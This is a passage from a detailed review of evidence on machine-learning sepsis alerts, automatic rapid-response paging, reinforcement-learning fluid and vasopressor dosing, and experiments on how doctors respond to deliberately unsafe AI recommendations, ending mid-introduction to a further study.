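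The interval for the fall in mortality ran from 0.3 to 3.5 points, so the benefit could be very small. The study also had no comparison group of emergency departments without the alert over the same months, and the period with the alert lasted less than five months. A new sepsis training course or a milder flu season could have produced a similar fall.

Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse said she would notify the doctor immediately. An effective alert would produce this pattern, since a warning that never reaches the doctor cannot speed up a prescription. But nurses presumably gave that answer for the patients who looked most ill, and doctors would have treated many of them quickly anyway.

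The San Diego team later added a large language model, which reads the clinical notes when COMPOSER is uncertain. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) compares the two versions. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of alerts from the original version and 18–22% from the new one. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but it varied so much between patients that the difference was not statistically significant.

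The fall in the share of alerts rejected may not mean that the new version raised fewer false alarms. It produced 1,978 alerts in eight months, or about 247 a month, compared with 2,539 in 20 months, or about 127 a month, for the original. If those counts are complete, clinicians rejected a smaller share of alerts but a larger number, roughly 50 a month compared with 35. Their answers also record only what they thought at the time. The share rejected would fall in the same way if the language model made its alerts more convincing without making them more accurate, and only a check of which patients really had infections could rule that out.

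### What the randomised trials found

The most direct test of whether machine learning improves on a simple rule took place in an emergency department in Thailand. Kijpaisalratana and colleagues randomly assigned shifts to a machine-learning alert on a screen that all staff could see, or to the department's usual rule-based alert. Taj and colleagues report these results for 574 patients with sepsis:

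| | Machine-learning alert | Rule-based alert |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within one hour | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| Antibiotics within three hours | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Median time to antibiotics | 46 minutes | 50 minutes |

The machine-learning alert did better, but it shortened the typical patient's wait by only four minutes. It may matter more for patients who would otherwise have waited longest, since the share still waiting after three hours fell from 11% to 5.5%. Staff knew which alert they were using, and that knowledge may have made them work faster. The trial was also too small to show whether fewer patients died.

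In an American trial, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or standard care plus a commercial machine-learning alert, which put a quiet flag in the record for the doctor and automatically messaged a pharmacist. According to Taj and colleagues, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for standard care alone. Part of the benefit probably came from involving the pharmacist, who can prepare the drug and remind the doctor, but the trial cannot separate this effect from that of the prediction.

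SCREEN, by far the largest of the sepsis trials, tested a rule called qSOFA and used no machine learning. The rule gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. A score of two or more sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who had to acknowledge it and document their response. The wards trained their staff to do this. NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors, reports that 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia started using the alert on randomly chosen dates between 2019 and 2021. The trial covered about 60,000 adults.

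Arabi and colleagues reported the results in *JAMA* in December 2024. Patients on wards with the alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% interval 7% to 23%), and staff measured lactate and gave fluids more often after an alert. Every ward used ordinary care first and the alert later, and the trial ran through the first waves of Covid-19, so the result depends on how well the analysis corrected for changes over time. The trial is still much stronger evidence than the TREWS or COMPOSER studies.

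SCREEN suggests that an alert can save lives without a very accurate prediction, if a particular person has to respond and knows what to do. It compared the alert with no screening, so it doesn't show that a simple rule is better than a learned model. A hospital that already has a simple alert and trained staff should probably expect machine learning to bring a smaller gain, like the one in Thailand.

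### When nurses' worries are the data

Clinicians' suspicions undermined the first Epic model, but they can be useful if the software alerts someone who doesn't yet share them. Nurses worried about a patient tend to check on that patient more often and write more notes, sometimes long before a test result changes. A doctor responsible for dozens of patients may not notice this.

One early warning system uses patterns in nurses' records to predict which patients are getting worse. NEJM Clinician reports that in a randomised trial across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the system, compared with 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. The difference is surprisingly large for a warning system and needs to be replicated elsewhere, but the randomised design makes it more credible.

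So an alert's usefulness depends on who receives it. An alert based on a doctor's own antibiotic order is useless to that doctor, but one based on a nurse's extra visits can give the doctor new information. It may also support a concern that the nurse found hard to put into words.

### Paging the critical-care team automatically

The Epic Deterioration Index predicts whether a hospital patient will get dangerously worse for any reason, including sepsis. RWJBarnabas Health, a health system in New Jersey, connected it to rapid response teams, the critical-care staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient deteriorates. Normally a nurse or doctor on the ward has to call them. At RWJBarnabas, a score of 60 or more out of 100 sends a message straight to the team's phones.

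In July 2026, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced the results of a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Rapid response team activated | 25.3% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly, which eased a worry that such systems would fill intensive care beds with patients who didn't need them.

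The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements over the same period could explain some of the difference. The hospitals also trained their staff, added alerts to the record and raised awareness of deterioration, and the researchers credit all the changes together. RWJBarnabas was also still moving its hospitals to Epic's records system in 2024, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review.

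A less obvious problem is that the software's score determines who counts as high-risk. If nurses measured vital signs more often after the training, they would catch more brief abnormal readings, and more patients with a fairly good outlook would reach a score of 60. The death rate among high-risk patients would then fall even if no lives had been saved. The raw death rates correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death, but adjusting for risk reduced this to 18%, which is some sign that the later patients were less ill. The adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospitals recorded. Deaths among all patients at the 11 hospitals would be a better measure, because the score cannot change who is included.

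The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An 18% fall in the odds of death would mean about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. Rapid response teams were activated for about 12 more patients per 100. If the benefit came only from those extra activations, more than a quarter of them would have had to prevent a death. Some patients probably benefited because the team arrived earlier, but the calculation suggests that the true effect of the paging is smaller than the reported 18%.

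Other studies of similar alerts have had mixed results. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested almost the same idea with a different algorithm at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. For 571 patients, software either sent alerts to the rapid response team or kept them hidden. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. This result does not support a large benefit, though a trial of that size could easily have missed a modest one.

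*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) reports more encouraging results for the same Epic index. At one academic hospital, a high score alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who then followed a shared procedure. The researchers compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. Patients just above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely (confidence interval: 0.8 to 20.1) to need a rapid response team, be transferred to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest. The result applies only to patients near the threshold.

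That hospital counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome, because it hoped the ward's own staff would deal with the problem first. The New Jersey hospitals aimed to call the team more often. Both aims are reasonable, so the number of calls is a poor measure of whether an alert works.

### What happens to the decision to call

Taking the decision away from the bedside is attractive because a nurse may not have seen the latest blood result, may be busy with another patient, or may hesitate to call a senior team about what could be a false alarm. Becker's Hospital Review reports that RWJBarnabas chose to bypass the nurse and the patient's own doctor to avoid delays and extra paperwork.

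The automatic message still leaves some room for human judgment. Even with the system in place, more than 60% of high-risk patients never had a rapid response team activated. Some were excluded by design, because the software sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the previous six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). In other cases the team presumably looked at the record and decided not to come. The person making that decision now starts with a score and the main reason for it, and no longer has the patient in view.

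This could be a poor trade if the nurse knows something important that is missing from the record, such as that the patient is breathing fast because she has just walked back from the bathroom. A quick phone call to the ward would solve that. The greater danger is that ward staff come to assume the software will call for help. A patient who looks terrible but scores 45 still needs a nurse to make that call, and the published results do not show whether nurses in New Jersey made fewer calls of their own.

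In another health system's 19 hospitals, specially trained nurses working remotely reviewed the hourly scores and contacted the rapid response team when they were concerned. Taj and colleagues report that patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals where the programme was running than at hospitals still waiting for it (95% interval 10% to 22%). The hospitals did not start in a random order, but this is better evidence than the New Jersey study because it compares hospitals with and without the programme over the same period. The benefit was about as large as with automatic paging, so the cost of the remote nurses is the only clear reason to remove their review.

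### Nurses who thought the alert was wrong

By contrast, some nurses have received alerts that they had little power to reject. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023 about an alert that flagged her patient for sepsis. She was confident that the alert was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce the same abnormal blood counts as an infection. She still drew his blood for a test, as the hospital's protocol required. She could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and said that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong.

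In a case the Associated Press reported in 2025, the required treatment was more dangerous. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had a patient whom the computer had flagged for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis and could not get rid of that much fluid. He told the supervising nurse, who instructed him to follow the protocol. A nearby doctor stepped in and ordered a slow infusion instead.

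These are two nurses' accounts, and nobody knows how often such cases occur. Nurses who are sure an alert is wrong will sometimes be mistaken, which is one reason hospitals write protocols. But when only about one alert in five is correct, most of the patients treated under a rule that requires treatment after every alert won't have sepsis. The rule in Beebe's hospital also made the nurse personally responsible for a wrong override, while following a wrong alert carried no risk for her. Under those conditions, a high acceptance rate mainly shows that nurses know they could be blamed for overriding.

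COMPOSER gives nurses more freedom because they can answer "no infection suspected" without asking a doctor first. That also makes it easier to refuse by mistake. None of the trials described here compared outcomes under different override rules, but the two accounts suggest that the rule should depend on what the protocol requires. An unnecessary blood test usually does little harm, so it makes sense to take the sample while the nurse and doctor discuss the alert. A large dose of fluid can endanger a dialysis patient before they have discussed it, so a nurse who objects should be able to withhold the fluid until a doctor has seen the patient.

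## Learned fluid and vasopressor doses in intensive care

After a sepsis alert, clinicians choose the treatment. In intensive care, this includes deciding how to keep blood pressure high enough to supply the organs. They can give intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the circulation, or a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Patients who need vasopressors because sepsis has made their blood pressure dangerously low are in septic shock, and norepinephrine is usually the first vasopressor they receive.

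Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the body and can harm the organs, and too much vasopressor increases the risk of bleeding and stroke. Guidelines suggest about 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, followed by a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, but doctors vary widely in what they do after that. Researchers hoped that old records of similar patients treated differently would show which doses work best.

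### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues describe how it works and how they rebuilt it from the records of 18,143 patients with sepsis.

The program divides each patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step it uses vital signs, blood tests and other measurements to assign the patient to one of 750 clusters of patients with similar readings. Each cluster is a "state", and the program treats everyone in it the same way, however they reached it.

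The treatment at each step is one of 25 actions, from a grid of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a grid of this kind. For four-hour steps, its levels are:

| Level | Fluid over four hours | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Under 500 mL | Under 0.08 |
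| 2 | 500 to 999 mL | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1,999 mL | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

The AI Clinician divides doses into levels that each cover a similar number of past decisions. Most four-hour steps involve little fluid, so the middle level in Sivaraman and colleagues' version is only 75 mL.

The reward comes at the end. A patient who is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care earns 100 points, and one who has died loses 100. The program then works backwards to give every dose in every state a value:

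*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*r*(*s*′) + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the share of patients who moved to state *s*′ after receiving dose *a* in state *s*, and the sum is over all the states they could move to. The reward *r* is zero until the patient survives or dies. The last term is the value of the best dose in the next state, and *γ*, a number just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight.

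For example, suppose patients in some state can move to a better state worth 60 points or a worse one worth −20. If 70% improve on a low dose, that dose is worth 36 points (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20). If 50% improve on a high dose, that dose is worth 20 points, so the program recommends the low dose.

Choosing the dose with the highest estimated value favours doses whose recorded patients happened to do well. Sivaraman and colleagues' version assigns a value to any dose used at least six times in a given state. If 70% of patients in that state survive whatever dose they receive, there is about a 12% chance that all six patients on a particular dose survive. With hundreds of states and up to 25 doses per state, some doses with no benefit will get very high values by chance.

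IEEE Spectrum's *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* (2018) reports that the Imperial team trained the system on 17,000 cases and tested it on another 79,000. The system generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, and mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations. This comparison can be misleading, as in the dialysis studies, because doctors tend to give unusual doses to patients who are unusually ill.

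### Scoring a rule that nobody followed

To estimate how patients would have done under the software's doses, researchers use off-policy evaluation. The usual method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the new rule would have. Sun and Tang give the weight of patient *i* as a product over all the decisions in the stay:

*wᵢ* = ∏ *π*(*a* | *s*) / *μ*(*a* | *s*)

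The top of the fraction is the probability that the new rule would choose the dose the patient received, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. If *Gᵢ* is the patient's total reward, the estimated value of the rule is

*V* = Σ *wᵢGᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Suppose five patients each had three decisions between a low and a high dose. The new rule chooses the high dose 80% of the time, and doctors chose it 20% of the time. Each high dose a patient received multiplies that patient's statistical weight by 4, and each low dose divides it by 4.

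| Patient | High doses received | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 64 | 100 (survived) |
| B | 2 | 4 | −100 (died) |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 100 (survived) |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | −100 (died) |
| E | 0 | 0.016 | −100 (died) |

Three of the five patients died, but the estimated value of the new rule is 88 out of a possible 100. If patient A had also died, the estimate would have been −99. The effective sample size, (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*², is about 1.1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient.

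This problem is worse in real stays, which involve more decisions. Sun and Tang follow patients for up to 80 hours, or 20 four-hour steps. If doctors chose the rule's dose half the time at each step, about one patient in a million would match it at all 20. Sun and Tang therefore cap the largest weights and score a softened version of the rule that sometimes copies doctors. These changes make the estimate steadier, but it no longer describes exactly the rule a hospital would use.

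Sivaraman and colleagues' version of the AI Clinician scored 83.8 by this kind of method, within the original's range of 80 to 90. If we ignore the discount *γ*, a score of 83.8 means that about 92% of patients would survive. That figure may be right, but the score is weak evidence for it because it depends so heavily on a few patients.

### When random doses look as good as doctors' doses

Records also contain little information about treatments that doctors rarely gave. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, show how much this matters in ICU-Sepsis, a simulation that other researchers built from intensive care records to compare learned rules. Of the 17,825 combinations of its 713 states and 25 actions, only 2,238 (about one in eight) occurred more than 20 times in the records.

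For the other combinations, the simulation has to assume an outcome. By default, a rare dose has the average effect of the common doses in the same state. The software also offers a harsher assumption, under which any rare dose leads to death. These are the survival rates under each:

| | Rare doses have an average effect | Rare doses are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Doses chosen at random | 0.780 | 0.008 |
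| Doctors' doses | 0.782 | 0.416 |
| Best rule that uses only common doses | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Under the first assumption, the simulation treats rare doses as average ones. Picking doses at random is then almost as good as being treated by a doctor, because most random choices are rare doses. This result is hard to believe. Under the second assumption, the simulation counts every patient who receives a rare dose as dead. This is just as hard to believe, because nearly half of the patients treated by simulated doctors receive at least one.

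The harsh assumption gives a lower limit, and the default assumption gives an upper limit if rare doses are no better than common ones. Neither figure is an estimate of what would happen to real patients. Alif and colleagues count one rule as better than another only if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. Among comparisons where rare doses matter, 46.3% passed this test. Only 6.6% passed when the researchers dropped the assumption that rare doses have no hidden benefit.

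Without that assumption, the records are compatible even with random doses saving 99.7% of patients. That figure is implausible, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the designers' assumptions. A published score for a learned rule is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how often the rule departs from common practice.

### How four-hour steps can reverse cause and effect

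Dividing a stay into regular steps can also change the apparent order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 9:10 and the doctor raises the norepinephrine dose at 9:20. If a step runs from 8:00 to 12:00, a common method pairs the new dose with readings from before 8:00, when the pressure was normal. In the processed data, the doctor seems to have given a large dose to a stable patient, whose pressure then collapsed. Pairing the dose with readings from its own step causes a different error, because some of those readings already reflect the drug's effect.

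In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) looked for this problem in the records of intensive care patients on insulin infusions. Fixed time steps reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of the pairs in which a glucose reading came before a change in insulin.

They then trained dosing rules on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes and tested the rules on the same simulator to compare predicted with actual results. Every rule trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. Evaluation on the old data did not reveal this. For rules trained on two-hour or four-hour steps, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the rules achieved.

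The reversed order comes from processing the records, before any algorithm is applied, so the AI Clinician's four-hour steps probably have some of the same problem. The size of the error could be quite different in sepsis. Frost and colleagues studied simulated glucose rather than blood pressure in septic shock, and they didn't test the type of algorithm that the AI Clinician uses, which first estimates how patients move between states.

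Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis records. With a fixed model of doctors' behaviour, the rules learned with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall. However, they judged the rules by importance weighting, which becomes less stable as shorter steps increase the number of decisions. Their result is a good reason to stop using four hours by default, but it doesn't show that patients would do better with one-hour advice.

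### An apparent gain in a stroke registry

Even when doses are common and recorded times are accurate, a learned rule can appear to improve outcomes because the patients treated according to it were healthier. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tried to improve the choice of clot-preventing drugs and statins after a stroke, using a Korean registry of 129,033 patients, of whom 44,894 were included in the main analysis.

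Importance weighting was useless even with only two decision points per patient, because its effective sample size was 0.21% of the sample, or fewer than 100 patients if that percentage held for the whole group. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the total reward under the new rule.

In the first results, the learned rule scored 0.0069 higher than doctors (p = 0.048) on a standard reward based mainly on disability after three months. Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours raised the advantage to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This larger advantage looked statistically secure but was still small, at most about 0.06 of a point on a disability scale from 0 to 6 if it came entirely from less disability.

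The reward was flawed because it was based on the final outcome. Patients with mild strokes usually do well on any of the drugs, so the drug got credit for the stroke being mild. Rhee trained another model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. With this reward, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291).

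This correction might also have removed some real benefit. Rhee's cautious estimate is that it removes 27% of a true effect, which would have reduced the apparent gain of 0.0101 to about 0.0074. The actual drop was much larger, so most of the apparent gain probably came from confounding, though a small benefit remains possible.

The E-value, a common check, did not catch the error. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. Rhee's approximate E-value for the larger gain was 18.4, which would normally be very reassuring. But stroke severity was recorded, and it distorted the result through the reward. The AI Clinician's reward, survival, also depends heavily on how ill patients were at the start. The system's 750 states partly correct for this, but Rhee did not test whether the correction is sufficient.

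### Penalties for dangerous doses

Researchers who build these systems have tried to make them safer. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the Imperial team defined four kinds of hazardous decision with clinical experts' help. These included giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, and giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure was already high. The team retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the records.

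| | Hazardous decisions among 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained version made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than doctors, a fairly modest improvement. A penalty discourages a dose but still allows it if its estimated value is high enough. Software that never displayed hazardous doses would be safer, provided "hazardous" was defined correctly.

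Doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated in 54% of the cases where it occurred, mostly in patients who were otherwise less ill. These decisions count as dangerous under the definition. Some were probably mistakes, but others may have been good judgment.

The team also reported that the penalty lowered the rule's estimated value only slightly, from 99.5 to 90. If survival still counted as 100 points and death as −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody dies. That is implausible for patients with sepsis in intensive care, so the estimate is probably faulty.

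Another safeguard is to keep the software's recommended doses close to what doctors already give. Sun and Tang's algorithm ignores any dose that doctors would be unlikely to give in the patient's state. In Alif and colleagues' benchmark, one learned rule had a survival rate of 0.803 under either assumption when limited to common doses. Without the limit, its rate ranged from 0.705 to 0.802, depending on the assumption.

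This limit is sensible because it removes the need to guess what rare doses do. It doesn't remove confounding by indication, which affects common doses too. It also gives up part of the original aim, because a rule restricted to common doses can't be used to find a rare dose that works better.

### A narrower rule for starting vasopressin

Doctors sometimes add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, when norepinephrine isn't enough. When to start it is a smaller question than how to dose fluids and vasopressors, and may be easier to answer, but no randomised trial has established the best time. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin or wait. They developed the rule on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on data from 10,217 patients at 227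 other hospitals.

| In the 227 test hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule (95% interval 9% to 27%), after adjustment for how ill patients were from hour to hour. The result was similar in three separate sets of records. This evidence is more convincing than that for the AI Clinician because the rule covers a single yes-or-no decision and was tested on a large set of outside records.

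But the adjustment may not have been enough. The E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor with a fairly modest link to both treatment and death could explain the whole result. The source of the infection and how quickly doctors dealt with it are plausible candidates, and the model included neither. Patients whose treatment matched the rule also had less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy. Vasopressin may protect the kidneys, but that is a surprisingly large effect for the timing of one drug.

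The result also weakened, losing statistical significance, when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave each part of the reward equal weight, or put less weight on later rewards. When they adjusted for differences between hospitals and intensive care units in the largest set of records, the odds were 13% lower, but the interval just included no difference.

Kalimouttou and colleagues found that simpler rules did worse than doctors, but under those rules vasopressin started only after signs such as very high lactate or a large norepinephrine dose. Since the learned rule treats nearly everyone early, the obvious comparison is with starting vasopressin in every patient soon after shock begins. As a check on their method, the researchers examined starting the drug two hours after onset and found no link with lower mortality. The learned rule may therefore time the drug better, or confounding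 may have made it look better than it is. A trial that randomly assigned patients to usual care, early vasopressin or the learned rule could distinguish these explanations.

### Bad advice in a simulated ward

If such software reaches patients, its safety will depend partly on whether doctors notice bad recommendations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 doctors in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose fluid and vasopressor doses for six patients with sepsis, saw a recommendation, and could then change the doses. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

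The researchers had written all six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were dangerously high or low. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

The published summary gives a higher figure, saying that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations. This includes cases where they did not stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have prevented harm. The 29% figure for safe recommendations leaves out such requests, so the fair comparison is with 83%. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 36% of the cases with safe advice. Counting those requests would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors both stopped the dose and asked for a second opinion.

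The rate on a real ward may be even lower than 83%. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the software on live patients. A moderately wrong dose would be harder to notice on a busy night. Refusing a safe dose, however, was not always a mistake, because the doctors' own first choices for the same patient varied widely.

For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had planned to stop. Junior doctors also asked for senior help more often than experienced ones (70% compared with 28%), so they may use such software safely only when a senior colleague is available.

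### Explanations that could not reveal the error

The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the measurements that most influenced the advice and the predicted effect on mortality. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the software's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself.

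The explanations therefore don't seem to have helped doctors spot unsafe advice. But the study was too small to rule out a modest difference in how much attention the explanations received. A more basic problem was that each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who read them carefully would have found no clue that the dose was wrong.

The doctors probably didn't need much help with these cases, since colleagues who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to the eye-tracking study. Explanations might matter more for less obvious errors, which other experiments have tested more directly.

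The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more than those who rated it lower. A hospital that chooses software by asking doctors whether they like its explanations could easily pay for a feature that few of them use.

### Doctors who take half the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding treatment for four patients from old records, the first without advice and the other three with real recommendations from the researchers' version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when the software disagreed with what most clinicians had done, so the study shows how people handle disagreement, and its acceptance rates would not apply to ordinary use.

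Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every decision. They had usually chosen a treatment before considering the advice, though it sometimes made them doubt themselves. Two relied on the advice, accepting at least part of every recommendation. Three considered each recommendation as a whole, following it when they were unsure and dismissing it when they were confident.

The largest group, 12 clinicians, negotiated, meaning they might accept the vasopressor but not the fluid, change the amount, or try fluid first and keep the vasopressor for later. The advice had no influence on 18 of their 36 decisions, and they followed it completely in six. They also rated the software as more useful than the other clinicians did.

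When doctors accept only part of a recommendation, the estimated benefit of such a system is even harder to trust. Researchers calculate the value of a learned rule by assuming that doctors follow it at every step. A doctor who gives the recommended vasopressor without the recommended fluid is combining the software's rule with her own, and nobody has estimated how patients would do under that combination. An acceptance rate doesn't describe her decision well either, because one person might count it as agreement and another as an override.

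Seeing the software's advice changed clinicians' decisions only slightly. They chose the same direction of treatment as the software for both fluids and vasopressors in about 42% of cases with the advice and 33% without it. Explanations made the software seem more useful to clinicians but did not make them agree with it more often.

Some clinicians objected to the design of the dose levels. One clinician said of a recommendation for 75 mL of fluid over four hours, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her". Others were unwilling to commit an unstable patient to a dose for four hours, when they would normally give fluid and check the response within an hour or two.

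Eleven clinicians wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The software had no access to such tests. A doctor who overrides it after doing one has better evidence, so hospitals should encourage that kind of override.

### Whether any system has guided live treatment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a learned rule for fluid and vasopressor doses to guide patients' care. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that applied reinforcement learning to old records. Only three, including one on insulin, had tested their models in a prospective human trial, and none of the three was among the sepsis dosing studies the review cites. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their vasopressin rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it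 at the bedside.

The Imperial team planned to test the AI Clinician in a hospital. In 2018, IEEE Spectrum reported that the software would receive live patient data and make recommendations that doctors could not see. The researchers would then check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to choose the treatment the software recommended. The team's papers from 2022 to 2025 instead cover old records and the simulated ward, and in the last of them Festor and colleagues say such systems are not yet in clinical use.

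That hidden test could show whether the software copes with missing or delayed data, and how often it recommends a dose that any doctor would stop. Because the test would have the same selection problem as the old records, finding out whether the advice saves lives would require a trial in which doctors see it for some patients, chosen at random, and not for others.

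## Experiments on when doctors follow advice: antibiotic switching and explanations

Hospital records rarely show how doctors respond to bad advice, because nobody labels the advice as bad when it appears. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using vignettes, short written descriptions of patients, and deciding beforehand which recommendations will be wrong. They then observe how doctors respond. Many of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

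### Moving patients from a drip to tablets

Hospital doctors often start antibiotics through a vein, because the drug reaches the blood quickly and they don't yet know much about the infection. Once the patient is stable, tablets often work just as well, and removing the tube from the vein lowers the risk of a new infection. The doctor must judge whether the patient will stay stable, can take drugs by mouth, and has an infection that an available tablet can treat. According to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, 19% of patients in England stay on intravenous antibiotics after they meet the criteria for switching. Useful software would therefore often have to make doctors less cautious about switching.

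In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested advice on this decision with 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals. Each clinician read 12 vignettes and decided whether the patient in each could switch. For some vignettes, they saw only the patient's data and a national checklist. For others, they also saw a machine-learning model's recommendation, a second recommendation calculated from guidelines, and optional pages explaining both. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to two groups, which saw the advice for different vignettes.

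Most decisions were about the same with or without the advice. The clearest change was in one case where both tools advised against switching. The published odds ratio of 0.13 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.50) is consistent with about 15 of 21 clinicians switching this patient without the advice and about 5 of 21 with it. The effect is large, but with 12 cases to compare, there was roughly a 6% chance that at least one difference this large would appear by luck.

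If the effect is real, the software made clinicians more cautious, although the usual problem is that patients switch too late. The advice in that case matched what the patient's own doctors had done, but this is weak evidence that the advice was right, since those doctors may also have waited too long. The experiment also can't show whether the model or the guideline tool changed clinicians' minds, because the clinicians saw both together.

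Some of the model's recommendations were deliberately wrong, and Bolton and colleagues report that clinicians could "identify and ignore incorrect advice", though their summary gives no rate. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), from the research network behind the study, presents this result as a challenge to worries about automation bias, but the experiment was too small to support that. If 10 of 21 clinicians would have switched a patient without advice, another seven or eight would have had to switch because of wrong advice for the difference to be statistically significant.

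Clinicians opened the model's explanations 9% of the time. When they did, they spent about a quarter of their time on the case reading them. The researchers had recruited through personal contacts and the British Infection Association's mailing list, so these clinicians were probably more interested than most. Doctors on a busy ward might open explanations less often.

### Sixty patients and a wrong label

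The clinicians in the antibiotic study could compare the advice with a checklist and a full set of patient data. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested doctors who could check the advice only against their own results.

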